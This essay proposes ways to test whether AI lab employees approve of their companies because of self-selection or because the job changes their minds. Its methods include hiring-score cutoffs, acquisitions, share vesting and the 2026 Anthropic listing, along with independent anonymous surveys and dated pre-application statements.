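Suppose a lab scores its candidates out of 100 and hires those who score at least 70. Candidates who score 69 and 70 are nearly alike, and luck largely decides which of them gets the job. If two years later those who just made it think much better of the company than those who just missed, self-selection is an unlikely explanation, because both groups wanted to work there. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. Many more people want to join the labs' safety teams than the labs can hire, so near misses should be easy to find.

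In principle, this is a better comparison than the one with people who declined. Its main flaw is that rejection can change people's opinions. Suppose 55% of both groups approved of the company when they applied, and two years later 65% of those hired and 45% of those rejected do. The job may have raised approval by 10 points among those hired, while resentment lowered it by 10 among those rejected. Or approval may have fallen by 10 points everywhere, in which case the job accounts for the whole 20-point gap. Distinguishing these explanations requires a third group that neither joined nor was rejected.

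The comparison also fails if interviewers raise the scores of candidates whose views they like. An interviewer at Anthropic who liked a candidate's answer about the mission might give her an extra point, which would make believers more common just above the bar than just below it. Researchers could check for this by comparing what the two groups thought when they applied. Even without this problem, the result would apply only to borderline candidates, who may be more or less impressionable than the lab's first choices.

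### Staff who came with an acquisition

When one company buys another, the staff of the purchased company get an employer they never applied to. If they come to think as well of it as the people who did apply, that favours belief change. If they still think less well of it after several years, counting those who left, selection probably explains much of the approval among the people who applied.

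Two purchases in 2026 are possible test cases. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool. Nvidia confirmed in September that it was buying Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Cursor is the better case because Nvidia mainly sells chips to AI labs and is not usually counted as one.

But staff who didn't choose the new owner can still choose whether to stay, and those who stay may be the ones who like it. A sale can also make staff rich in the same week that it changes their colleagues, so researchers couldn't easily separate the effect of the money from the effect of the new colleagues. For both purchases, the best time for a first survey was before anyone had heard of the deal. Researchers starting now would have to rely on old public posts or on what staff remember thinking.

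### Vesting dates, share sales and the Anthropic listing

An employee's financial stake can change overnight without her learning anything new about her company's effect on the world. When a batch of shares vests, she has less to lose by leaving. When she sells shares, her wealth depends less on the company, and when the share price jumps, she becomes richer.

If the fear of losing unvested shares keeps an employee's opinion of the company high, that opinion should fall slightly after a large batch vests. Employees who joined in different months vest at different times, so researchers can compare two colleagues in the same week, one just past a vesting date and one just short of it, who have read the same news and attended the same meetings.

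Anthropic's listing changed the financial stakes of nearly all its staff at once. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares were priced at $83 in the offering and opened at $111.50 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). By the following Tuesday they had fallen well below $83 (Tangermann, *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, 2026). If the share price drives opinion, staff should have thought best of the company on the first morning and less of it five days later.

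The first day is a poor test, though. Dario Amodei promised that day that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, so an employee who thought better of the company that evening may have been responding to the promise. Staff also expected the listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, so part of any effect on opinion could have come weeks earlier.

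The fall is more useful because Tangermann connects some of it to high inflation figures and new tariffs, which had nothing to do with whether Anthropic does good. If staff approval dropped after such news, the drop would be hard to explain as learning about the company.

Researchers who weren't already surveying staff in November missed this, but more shares will become available for sale. Investors with less than 0.5% of the company can start selling on 15 December, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, and Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists further releases well into 2027. Heavy selling by outsiders could lower the price on days when employees gain no new right to sell. Employees can next sell after the company's first results as a listed company, early in 2027. Surveys around both kinds of date could separate the effect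 of employees' shares losing value from the effect of being able to sell them.

After that, most staff will have to fix the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days before a sale, and many will have to wait 60 days, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. This helps researchers because a recent loss of faith in the company can't explain a sale that an employee scheduled two months earlier. If her opinion changes just after the sale, the sale is a more plausible cause.

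The same rule creates a problem because, Mint reports, it is also meant to let executives speak more openly to staff about sensitive business matters. If they do, employees will learn more about the company just as their stakes change. Most of what they learn would presumably be financial, but news of an unreleased model could affect both the share price and what staff think of the company's effect on the world.

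According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to go public, so researchers could still survey its staff well beforehand. Until then, OpenAI's staff would be an imperfect comparison group for Anthropic's, because investors treat Anthropic's shares as a guide to OpenAI's value.

The main limitation of all these dates is that they test only the quick effects of money. An opinion formed over three years of being well paid may not change in the week someone's shares vest. Finding no change would be evidence against a strong day-to-day influence, but it wouldn't show that the pay had never mattered. Former employees could help, because many still own shares. If those who kept their shares still approve of the company while those who sold come to approve of it less, the shares may matter more than working there did, though people who like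 the company are also more likely to keep its shares.

### Who could run the survey, and whether staff would answer honestly

A lab could run most of these surveys more easily than anyone else, because it knows who applied, how they scored and when their shares vest. Outsiders have no reliable list to sample from, and published headcounts differ widely. In November 2026, Free Press Journal put Anthropic's headcount at more than 2,500, while *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put it at roughly 5,300.

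But few employees with doubts would want to share them with their employer, and a lab might not publish an embarrassing result. It would be better for the lab to supply the contact details and dates, and for a university to collect the answers and keep them from the lab. The two should agree before the survey starts that the university will publish whatever it finds.

AIWI has already built part of what such a test would need. Coventry University helped develop its survey of lab staff, and the university's ethics board approved it. To keep out impostors, the survey includes trivia that only industry insiders would be likely to know. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and any contact details are stored separately from the answers.

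These protections work well for a single survey, but they make it hard to follow anyone over time. Each respondent could make up a code from facts only she would know and enter it again in later rounds. Some people will forget their codes, and others will worry that their start date, team and vesting date are enough to identify them, which is true on a small team. Researchers should collect broad ranges instead of exact dates where the design allows, and never publish results for small groups.

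Employees who answer anonymously needn't fear punishment, but they may still want to influence the result. AIWI tells staff that it doesn't compare or rank companies, so their answers can't help or hurt their employer. Researchers could hardly promise the same if they asked whether each lab is net positive. Anthropic's employees reportedly hold $232 billion of its shares, according to Compton, and some might hesitate to help produce a headline saying that half the staff think the company does harm. An employee who wants stricter regulation might exaggerate her doubts to make such a headline more likely. Researchers could weaken both motives by combining several labs in the published figures and releasing them only after the two years are up, though the public would then learn less about any one company.

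Many applicants will claim to admire the company if they suspect that a recruiter will see their answers. This would inflate the approval measured at the offer stage, so the survey would overstate selection and understate any later improvement in opinion. This is another reason for someone outside the lab to ask the questions, preferably before the first interview.

### Checking one person's testimony

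A journalist with a single source inside a lab can look for dated statements she made about it before she joined. These are more reliable than her memory, since people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. If an old statement differs from what she says now, he should ask which fact or argument changed her mind, and when she came across it.

Suppose an employee says her view of the company changed because she watched it delay a release for two months after a safety test went badly. A listener can ask whether anyone else will confirm this, and whether it bears on the company's effect on its rivals or only on its own safeguards. If she says only that she came to understand the situation better, the listener should ask what she understands now that she didn't before. If she can't name anything, she may have had good reasons and forgotten them, but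 the listener can't check them and should give the change little weight.

How much a researcher can learn depends on what the employee wrote down. Carlsmith's essay is a good model because it gives a verdict on Anthropic, a rough probability of catastrophe and several points on which he expected to differ from his colleagues. These points, such as his doubts about whether Anthropic would ever drop out of the race alone, are especially useful to compare with what he says later.

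Another recruit, about to join a frontier lab's safety team, published a forum post on the arguments for and against such jobs. The writer warned that a lab would probably change a newcomer's views, perhaps too slowly for the newcomer to notice. They thought this was mostly bad but conceded that people at the lab might be right. The writer also pointed out that it can't be good for every lab to become more powerful than the others. But the post discusses lab jobs in general and doesn't rate the writer's new employer, so if the writer later called that lab net positive, we couldn't tell from the post whether this was a change of mind.

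Both wrote after accepting their jobs, when the prospect of the job could already have affected their opinions. A person who wants outsiders to be able to check her testimony later should write a statement before she applies. In it, she should say whether she thinks the company is net positive and how sure she is, where she disagrees with it, and what would change her mind in either direction. Once she has an offer, she can add what she stands to gain from the shares. She doesn't need to publish any of this, as long as she leaves a dated copy with a friend who will bring it up in two years.
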